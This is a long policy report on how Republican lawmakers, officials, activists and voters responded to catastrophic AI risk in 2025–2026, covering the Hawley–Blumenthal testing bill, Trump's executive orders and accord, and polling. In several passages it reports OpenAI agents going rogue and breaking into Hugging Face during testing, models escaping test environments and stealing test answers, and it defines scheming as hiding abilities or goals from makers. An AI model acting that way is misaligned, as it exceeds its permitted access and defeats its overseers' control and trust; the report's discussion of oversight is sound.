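Hawley was far from the only speaker to denounce transhumanism at the 2025 conference, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, described the religious objection in an interview with Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. He said it rests on the belief that God created people in his own image and gave them a special place on Earth, so nothing else should supersede them. Steinhauser thinks this is the crux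 of the issue for the right.

Joe Allen, who works with Bannon on *War Room*, goes further and considers the attempt to build a mind greater than man's "among the most blasphemous endeavors". He told Woolf that the makers intend to create "a de facto God", and that even an atheist should find this disturbing. Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's book on transhumanism, *Dark Aeon*.

Other believers want much less than binding limits. A group of ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they hoped AI would accelerate, but responsibly. One of them, the pastor and teacher Jeff Grenell, worries mainly that AI is replacing critical thought. He lets his students use it for an outline but not for a manuscript.

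If superintelligence were proven safe, the ministers would no longer have to fear losing control of it and could presumably accept it. Allen would still object to building it, because he considers even an obedient superintelligence an idol. Such convictions can sustain a movement when technical findings are reassuring, but they give no reason for alarm to Republicans who don't share the theology.

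### What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do

To address loss of control, Hawley introduced a bill with Blumenthal 25 days after the 2025 speech. The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros). It applies to a company as soon as the company takes steps to start such a training run.

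These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which also runs the national nuclear-weapons laboratories. The department would have 90 days to set it up. On request, developers would hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), along with details of how it works.

The department would then estimate how likely the system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control and "scheming", in which a system deceives its makers by hiding its abilities or goals. Testers would attack the model as skilled criminals might, using jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to drop its safeguards). Where feasible, independent assessors would test it too. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them.

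The bill forbids developers to release a system unless they take part in testing and supply what the department asks for. It sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that did badly on every test. But the bill doesn't define taking part, so an energy secretary might insist that developers wait for the results. Anyone who breaks either rule would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

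The release ban applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so it would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The duty to take part in government testing would have applied if the models were above the threshold, but no one knows whether the testers would have noticed the problem first.

One weakness of the threshold is that it measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing, the secretary may propose a new definition, but Congress has to enact it.

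Within 360 days the department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing and on monitoring AI hardware. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a personal blog, notes that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers and no new money. It still calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme", because developers must hand over information or pay, and expects active regulation to follow. Sacks's fear that testing will turn into an approval process therefore has some basis in the bill's text, although Congress would have to pass another law before the department could refuse a licence.

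Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on this bill in September 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to its text and quotes their letter to congressional leaders, in which they wrote that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Johnson had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess that ran past Election Day. Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support the bill on 30 September, and there is no sign that the Senate has voted on it since. If the Senate does not vote before this Congress ends in early January, the bill lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

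### The OpenAI investigation

On 8 or 9 September 2026, Hawley, as chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman and opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. He told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He called OpenAI "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue, and complained that it had redacted important details from its report. He asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with internal documents.

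CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that the investigation also covers "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". Hawley drew on the warnings of Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". That complaint is partly about consent. Unlike an investor who risks his own money, a company that risks human extinction endangers people who never agreed to the risk and won't share the gains. This is objectionable even if the chance of extinction is far below 10 percent, as long as it isn't negligible.

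Car makers must meet federal safety standards, even though the harm from a car crash stays local. Hawley is asking for less than that, since his bill sets no standard that a model must meet. This weakens a reply that defenders of the industry could make, that every new technology puts bystanders at some risk and that the public never voted on cars.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models. Hobbhahn recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, which the bill's ban on release does not cover. Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

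Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley used the hearing to promote a second bill, which he had announced the previous day. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents. The bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both.

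Sacks says much the same, but he thinks existing product law is enough. Hawley wants to write the rule into law, but the word "reckless" may cause him trouble because courts generally reserve it for people who knew of a serious risk and ignored it, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. If the new bill replaced negligence claims rather than adding to them, it could make AI companies harder to sue. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified, urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

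Hawley got little support from the other Republicans on his subcommittee. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, while Ashley Moody asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting.

### Bannon's demands

Bannon has talked about an AI apocalypse for longer than Hawley. By June 2025 he was calling Amodei, Musk and Altman horsemen of the apocalypse on *War Room*. He predicted the most radical transformation in human history, and said the most irresponsible people were bringing it about because they wanted eternal life, money and power. "It must be stopped," he concluded, in remarks quoted in Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025).

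A few days after a conservative conference in late 2025, Bannon told Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), "We are summoning the demon", a line Musk had used in 2014. A demon that nobody can send back is a fair image of losing control of AI, but Bannon did not explain how that would happen. He went on to ask whether the "tech bros" or the American people would run the country.

He was more precise in October 2025, when he signed a one-sentence statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, as did Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who advised Trump early on, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and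 Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The institute funds Transformer's publisher.) The proposed prohibition goes much further than Hawley's bill, under which a company could build a superintelligence and sell it after cooperating with the tests.

The next demand, for government approval of models well short of superintelligence, came in a letter that Humans First sent Trump in mid-May 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) counts more than 60 signatures, and WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* counts Bannon and 60 others, including around three dozen church leaders. Kremer and Steinhauser signed, and The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

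The signatories wanted Trump to issue an executive order. According to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, they supported "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before release, and pointed out that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft. An aircraft that fails certification cannot fly, so the comparison implies that an AI system that failed its evaluation could not be released, which goes well beyond Hawley's bill. Axios reports that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

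They mostly described dangers from misuse and carelessness. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* quotes them on systems that help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes a longer list of dangers from models "deployed recklessly or without proper safeguards", including dangers to elections and national defence. Neither passage mentions an AI system that resists its makers. Such systems were in the news two months later, and neither the approval rule nor Hawley's release ban would have covered them.

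Bannon's speech at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September was milder about the end of the world but harsher about China. "We're not doomers," he said, but he would not give the industry carte blanche. He wanted to curb the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China, and to send home every Chinese national in the laboratories, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Expelling researchers might reduce theft, but it would not stop a model from breaking out of its test environment. Sanders, who spoke just before him, hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI.

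### Greene and states' rights

Greene objected to a provision in Trump's 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. She had voted for the bill in the House without knowing about the provision. In the post that Woolf quotes, she called it "a violation of state rights" and said she would have voted no had she known. The Senate later removed the provision.

That objection is about federalism, and someone could share it whatever they believe about AI's dangers. Allen, Bannon's colleague, counts Greene among the politicians "clearly pointing out the dangers and the present damages", but this is his description of her and he doesn't say which dangers. It is unclear whether she has ever addressed loss of control directly. That post shows that she opposes preemption, meaning federal action that overrides state law, but it gives little reason to think she believes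 in catastrophic AI risk.

### The reasons each of them gives

| Reason | Who | In their words, or a reporter's summary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Hawley | "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" | CyberScoop |
| Loss of control | Bannon | "We are summoning the demon" | Blaze Media |
| Jobs | Hawley | "Only humans should drive cars and trucks." | Hawley |
| Jobs | Bannon | Summary of his warnings: "possible job devastation from AI" | Axios |
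| Children | Hawley | "protecting our children should be our lodestar" | Senator Hawley's office |
| Children | Bannon | Summary of the letter he signed: "potential threats to American security, children, workers" | WCBM |
| Federalism | Hawley | "we can't kneecap our state governments from moving first" | Hawley |
| Federalism | Bannon | "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade." | Woolf |
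| Federalism | Greene | "it is a violation of state rights" | Woolf |
| Religion | Hawley | "we are creatures, not deities" | Hawley |
| Religion | Bannon | "their own efforts for eternal life" | Salon |

Bannon's line fits only loosely under federalism. He was complaining that the industry would face no rules at all, and within a year he was asking for federal approval of new models, so he seems to care more about having AI regulated than about having the states do it.

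### Is catastrophe a late addition to an older quarrel?

A sceptic could say that Hawley, Bannon and Greene have fought Big Tech for years and are merely using catastrophic AI risk as a new argument against it. There is a good deal of evidence for this in Hawley's case. In *Senator Josh Hawley's Speech at the National Conservatism Conference* (2019), he was already setting a cosmopolitan elite against the great American middle. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) reports that earlier meetings of the same conference had discussed technology in terms of censorship, economic concentration and American culture.

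In September 2025, Senator Hawley investigated AI companies over chatbots that harm children, as his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) shows. The following January, Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) described his bet on children's safety, job fears and rising costs.

Hawley's article of June 2026 has a headline warning that AI will control us if we do not control it, but the text covers jobs, data centres and children. In it, he calls AI a tool that people can use for good or ill, and writes that its most dangerous frontier is "your child's bedroom". Three months later, after the break-ins and the researchers' warnings, he wrote to Altman about the death of all human beings.

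Hawley's defenders can point to the bill he put his name to in September 2025, ten months before the break-ins. It defined loss of control, scheming and superintelligence, and proposed a programme to study "existential threats to humanity". The bill had a co-sponsor and is weaker evidence of Hawley's own worries than his speeches are, but it shows that he was asking for a remedy before the danger was in the headlines.

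The objection is weaker against Bannon, who said in June 2025 that AI must be stopped and signed the superintelligence statement that October. His broadcasts came before the statement, and campaigners usually work with whoever already has an organisation. Both points count against a criticism that might be made of him, that he borrowed the cause from the Future of Life Institute. The institute organised both the statement and the assembly, and one of its people signed the Humans First letter.

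Hostility to the industry does not automatically lead to fear of extinction. Roger McNamee, an investor and sharp critic of the technology companies, told Woolf that a system which applies statistics to stored data cannot pose an existential risk, except by causing mass unemployment and then a revolution. If Hawley did change his emphasis after July, he did so after AI agents had broken into another company, which is a reasonable ground for changing it.

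The older fear of concentrated power is in tension with the newer fear of losing control of AI. Hawley's June article ends with C. S. Lewis's warning that the conquest of nature becomes "the conquest of some men by other men". That can happen only if AI obeys its owners, whereas loss of control means that it obeys nobody. Inspecting frontier models would help with both problems. Nationalisation, which his bill lists as an option, might prevent a careless company from losing control of a superintelligence, but it would also give the government the kind of concentrated power Hawley opposes.

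The order of Hawley's concerns also matters when Congress bargains. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for his GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or coach them toward self-harm. His bill on loss of control has won no comparable vote. If Republican leaders offered him the GUARD Act in exchange for dropping the other bill, he would have to decide which danger he considers greater, and as recently as June he had said it was the danger chatbots pose to children.

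## Officials and lawmakers who want some oversight without a slowdown

Some senior Republicans broadly want the government to learn early what a model can do, while companies go on building. They agree with neither Bannon, who wants the government to approve dangerous models before release, nor Trump, who calls the danger a hoax. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spent much of 2026 trying to increase the government's scrutiny of the most powerful models. In September, Thune was working with Democrats on a bill against the most catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte of California had already introduced his own bill.

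### Bessent and the banks

The fullest account of the officials' thinking is a Wall Street Journal article of 17 September 2026 by Josh Dawsey and Amrith Ramkumar, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Citing "people familiar with the matter", it reports that Bessent worried AI-led cyberattacks could wreak havoc on the nation's banks.

White House officials became alarmed in the spring, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that it said could exploit security flaws at an unprecedented pace. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, report for CNN that Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave access to a controlled group of companies. A senior official told the Journal that Mythos was a "red flashing light" and that days of round-the-clock calls followed.

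Bank software contains undiscovered flaws. If a model can find them quickly, thieves could use it to break in unless banks get it first and repair their systems. Early access gives banks a head start of some weeks, and the developer can work on its next model in the meantime. The argument doesn't depend on believing that AI will one day escape human control, which may be why it appealed to people who would never have signed Bannon's letter.

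This is mainly a fear of misuse. But the Hugging Face attack in July also made officials afraid of out-of-control models, according to the Journal. Their discussions widened to include attacks on local water and power utilities, which worried Vance, and biological weapons, which senior health officials sometimes joined them to discuss. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), citing The New York Times, describes another private debate about whether AI could destabilise the economy.

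RadarOnline's *White House Chaos Explodes* (2026), a tabloid article that relays Politico's reporting, places Wiles and Bessent between Sacks and two officials who wanted stronger regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his undersecretary Emil Michael. It reports that Hegseth and Michael were concerned that foreign rivals, above all China, might exploit the technology. It puts Wiles and Bessent in the middle because they wanted companies to show the government new models voluntarily.

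### The order Trump refused to sign in May

A White House team had spent months negotiating an executive order on reviewing new models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes the draft, under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 90 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", selected organisations that would get the models early. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified evaluations, and the Treasury would organise information sharing between AI companies and the people who defend critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

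The draft did not require companies to do any of this. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* claims that an earlier version would have required them to share their models, but the CNN report it cites, by Gold and Holmes, mentions only a voluntary process.

Some of this testing was already going on. Earlier in May the Commerce Department's standards institute had announced that major companies would share unreleased models for evaluation, though Gold and Holmes found that the announcement was no longer on the department's website. A former federal official told CyberScoop that companies used to do "a lot of hand holding" during such tests, and that agencies now felt ready to examine models themselves. The official also thought the administration's own early rhetoric against guardrails had made it hard to describe what it now wanted, because it had no better word than "guardrails."

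Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that it "could've been a blocker" when America was leading China.

Trump gave that explanation in public, but accounts of what changed his mind come mostly from unnamed officials. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* collects the reporting of The Washington Post, Politico and Axios. Cairncross and two other officials had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he had signalled that he could accept it. Late on Wednesday night he began to object that the voluntary system could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling anyone. Four months later the Journal also described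 a last-minute call from Sacks, citing people who knew what Wiles had told others about it.

The roles of Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg are less clear. The Post reported that both men had also called Trump before he decided. But in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report published by Gulf News, Musk calls this false and says Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta gave the same account of Zuckerberg's call. The Journal's article credits only Sacks with stopping the May order. Several newsrooms agree about Sacks, though all of them rely on anonymous officials.

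### The order he signed in June

Trump signed a slightly slimmed-down version on 2 June, at the urging of Wiles and Bessent, according to the Journal. Lennett calls the May draft "nearly identical" to the final order and identifies only one change, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Companies had pushed for 14 days, so Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) describes the result as a compromise.

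Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) repeats a claim, from a source cited by Axios, that Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council secured the shorter period, the voluntary framework and the clause against mandatory licensing. The leaked May draft already contained the framework and the clause, so Sacks did not win them with his call to Trump. He and Baasch may have won them earlier in the drafting.

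Under the order as published by the White House, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered", using a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A developer may ask whether its model is covered, hand it over for up to 30 days, and help the government choose the partners who get it next. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators coordinate their search for software flaws and decide which to repair first. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools.

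This closely matches Bessent's concern but leaves out other dangers. The NSA's test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen, or that deceived its makers, would not count as "covered" unless it was also good at hacking. The 30 days also come just before a model goes to partners, so a developer might have no reason to show the government a model that is still in testing, as OpenAI's was in July.

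Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

Sam Altman said the June order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed it but wanted the government to have the power to block releases that threaten national security. Lennett quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who worried instead that such open-ended orders can give officials new ways to control AI, including its content.

 

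His point has some merit, because a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review when the government can hurt it in other ways, as the Commerce Department showed with its order to Anthropic that same month.

### Daily meetings and a rejected regulator

After the dispute in May, Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss the risks and possible guardrails, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. They also tried to persuade Trump to take a more hands-on approach. They held regular calls with Altman and with Anthropic's executives, and some aides had to ask people in the industry how the technology worked. The NSA and the CIA took part in some of the evaluations. Some officials privately researched Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation, though the article does not report what they found.

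The group's biggest defeat was over the industry-funded regulator that Sacks had nicknamed a "DMV for AI". The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports, citing two people who had seen a draft, that an order to create it had circulated inside the administration. Demis Hassabis had pitched the idea to White House officials, and many executives supported it. Musk, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who did not support it, separately told Trump that they worried about who would sit on the new body and that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up.

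Musk and Zuckerberg's objection is reasonable, since a regulator funded by the leading companies could write rules that suit those companies. But both men compete with all three companies they named, so they were not neutral.

The Journal's account of these private conversations relies on unnamed sources, and much of it flatters Wiles and Bessent, so some of the sources may have been on their side. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* describes a "bitter civil war", but it takes its account of the meetings from the Journal without confirming it independently.

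By mid-September, the officials had not changed what Trump said in public, whatever they told him in private. Hours after he wrote that AI needed only a strong and smart president, he phoned in to an All-In event where Sacks and Huang were on stage and told the audience, "The robots will not be taking over."

### The accord and the "Super Intelligence Force"

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026: *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

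According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies committed to set up robust internal controls to track what their models can do, create internal teams for this work, cooperate with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding.

On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to settle some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes them from a White House statement:

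- By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

The controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models" and prevent them from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". That fairly describes what went wrong in July. The accord therefore covers what a model might do on its own, which the June order's hacking test does not. Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, but his administration has asked companies to guard against an early form of losing control of AI.

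The accord's weakness is its enforcement. Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for those audits and punishes false accounts. An AI company that missed a deadline under the accord would break no law, though it would risk bad publicity and Trump's displeasure.

In September, Trump promised an "AI Force" and an "AI Czar" while still dismissing doomsday predictions, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*. On 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Bessent and Vance are members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Membership gave Bessent a formal role in AI policy, but the group's announced purpose was to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead of the world, not to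 make AI safer.

| Measure | What it asks of companies | Penalty for refusing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May draft order, never signed | Government access for up to 90 days before partners get a model | None | Lennett |
| Order of 2 June | Government access for up to 30 days before partners get a model | None | The White House |
| Industry-funded regulator, never created | Funding for a body that would set standards | Not reported | Hindustan Times |
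| Accord of 29 September | Internal controls and team, outside auditor, board committee | None in law | CNA |
| "Super Intelligence Force", 4 October | Nothing; it coordinates federal agencies | None | iDNES.cz |

The Wiles–Bessent group lost 60 days of review time when Trump retreated in May, but it lost no power to compel anyone, because the draft had never included any. The accord supplements the June framework with checks inside the companies, but neither measure lets an official stop a release.

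### Republicans in Congress after the "hoax" posts

In the week of Trump's posts, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relays the interviews. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax," and suggested that anyone telling Trump otherwise should look at what Anthropic had seen. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who usually sides with Trump, also disagreed with calling the concerns a hoax. Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned colleagues against being "cavalier".

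These lawmakers made different points. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", which is a judgement about voters, not about whether the danger is real. Of those quoted, only Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana clearly described loss of control, a "Terminator risk" in which AI systems become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". MS NOW found that most of the lawmakers rejected Trump's position but that Republicans were struggling to say what the party's position should be.

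A few days later, on 23 September, Raw Story reported that Republicans were dismissing the apocalyptic warnings as a "blatant money grab". The two reports are compatible, because a lawmaker can believe both that AI is dangerous and that Amodei hopes to profit from saying so.

Republicans held roughly 270 seats in Congress at the time, so a little more than a dozen is about one in twenty. The interviews are good evidence about the people named in them, and they show that disagreement with Trump had spread beyond Hawley and the populist right and that some members would voice it seven weeks before an election. But lawmakers who agreed with Trump, or who feared him, had less reason to talk to a reporter about it, so the interviews can't establish how common the disagreement was.

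Anusha Mathur of the news site NOTUS sorted members of Congress by their public statements and the bills they had backed. Of the 118 Republicans on whom she found enough material, nearly 70 percent were generally positive toward AI and fewer than 15 percent were critical. She emailed every member to check her work, and only one Republican office asked for a change, to move its member from "mixed" to "positive".

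Mathur acknowledges that her method was subjective and that public comments may not capture a member's full views. She published her count in June, before the break-ins. More importantly, being positive toward AI is different from dismissing catastrophic risk. A senator who wants faster permits for data centres would probably count as positive but could still vote for safety audits. None of the Republicans she spoke to opposed all regulation.

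A recorded vote on a safety bill would be better evidence than interviews or a count of statements. The House adjourned that week until after the midterms. It had just passed a bill on data-centre electricity costs that did nothing about the dangers Kennedy described.

### Obernolte's frontier-model bill

Obernolte, who chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI in 2024, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would require developers to report AI incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. The companies that signed the accord have promised to do some of this, but the bill would make it a legal duty.

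He would also give the commerce secretary emergency powers to suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or use inside the company if the secretary found that the company's work on the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Bannon wants developers to wait for government approval, but Obernolte's bill would let them go ahead unless the government found a reason to stop them, so most models would reach the market without delay.

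Unlike the release ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Obernolte's emergency power applies to models still in the laboratory. But the secretary could act only on what he knew, and in July even OpenAI was slow to learn what its agents had done.

The word "imminent" also sets a high bar. The theft of some test answers would probably not have met it, although the reporting duty might have prompted officials to look more closely. If people lose control of AI through a series of incidents that each seem minor, the secretary may not have grounds to act until it is too late. A lower bar would cover more of these cases, but it would also let an official halt a model for weaker reasons, which is what Sacks fears.

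## What Republican voters think about AI catastrophe and regulation

Most Republican voters want the government to do more to regulate AI, though most don't see a high risk that it will wipe out humanity. Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post from 9 to 13 October 2026. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, while 24% saw a high risk of human extinction from its growth. At least 30% of Republicans therefore wanted more regulation without seeing a high risk of extinction.

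Pollsters have asked Republicans four kinds of questions about AI: whether it worries them in general, whether it could escape human control or end humanity, whether the government should test or approve models, and whether development should pause or the law should ban superintelligence. An answer to one is poor evidence about the others, because someone who dislikes AI in schools may still oppose a pause.

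### General worry about AI

Republicans are divided over whether AI is developing too fast. In an October AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans said it was, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Four months earlier, 66% of Republicans had said so in a poll for The Economist by YouGov (2026), while 28% were content with the pace.

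The Republican figure was lower in October even though the two pollsters got nearly the same result for the public as a whole, 64% and 65%. They recruit people differently and word the choice slightly differently. Trump also called the danger a hoax between the two polls, which may have reassured some of his voters. The national figure is also high when people aren't forced to choose. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) recorded 63% for "too quickly", with 16% of respondents picking "not sure".

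Republicans sound more positive when asked about AI's overall effect. In the ABC poll, 51% of them called it good for society and 47% called it bad, while 57% said it was good for them personally. People can give those answers and still expect harm. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of all Americans expect the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expect valuable ones, so at least a fifth expect both.

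Other results favour Trump and Sacks more clearly. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports a May 2026 Harris Poll survey in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Republicans were also less likely to expect AI to hurt their careers and wages (32%, against 40% of Democrats). In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, Republicans with a favourable view of AI outnumber those with an unfavourable one by 17 percentage points.

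The Harris figure measures a change in opinion, so it includes people who went from hating AI to distrusting it, and 56% of Republicans had not become more positive. It also predates the July break-ins. Still, it doesn't fit well with the idea that Republican voters as a whole are turning against AI. Many seem to like using it, and some have complaints unrelated to its speed. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told AP that AI could make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections. "So the speed doesn't really bother me," she said.

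### Loss of control and human extinction

Most Republicans told AP-NORC it was highly important that the government keep AI under human control. Among all adults, about eight in ten called this "extremely" or "very" important. These answers are weak evidence of fear, because hardly anyone would call human control unimportant, and people can value it without thinking it is in danger.

CBS News and YouGov asked more directly about AI harming people in a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, days after Trump's posts. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views did not closely follow partisanship. If so, many Republicans worry about AI acting on its own, but they worry at least as much about misuse, as Bessent and his colleagues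 did.

In the ABC poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 40% of Democrats and 34% of independents. More Republicans saw a high risk of several other harms. Majorities saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and of AI eliminating many jobs, and 55% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. People could become dependent in this way even if AI always obeyed them. Greater economic inequality, a worry more often associated with the left, was a high risk to 36% of Republicans.

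The fear of hacking probably matters most for policy, because the testing in Trump's June order covers only hacking. A Republican who thinks talk of extinction is silly can still support testing because of the hacking risk alone.

### How one word moves the answer

Ipsos finished a poll of registered voters for Reuters on 5 October and started the ABC poll on 9 October. In the Reuters poll, 62% thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In the ABC poll, only 33% of adults saw a high risk of human extinction. The public cannot have changed its mind that much in four days, and the difference between voters and adults is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points.

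Reuters asked what *could* happen, while ABC asked whether the risk was *high*. Somebody who puts the chance of disaster at 5% can agree that AI could get out of control without calling the risk high. The Reuters question also mentions losing control and a risk to the future, which could include outcomes short of extinction. When The Argument, a magazine, instead asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether AI was *likely* to make humanity extinct, 27% said yes (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

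The 62% covers voters of all parties. Republicans were nine points below the public on ABC's version, so they would probably have been below 62% on Reuters' version too, though how far below is a guess. Ipsos polls from the same fortnight can therefore support both an AI safety campaigner's claim that most voters fear for humanity's future and an opponent's claim that three Republicans in four do not see a high risk of extinction.

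### Regulation and testing

Most Republicans supported regulation in every independent poll here, but the size of the majority varied considerably. Besides ABC's 54%, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation. In the spring, Annenberg researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found that nearly two-thirds of respondents thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a bipartisan majority.

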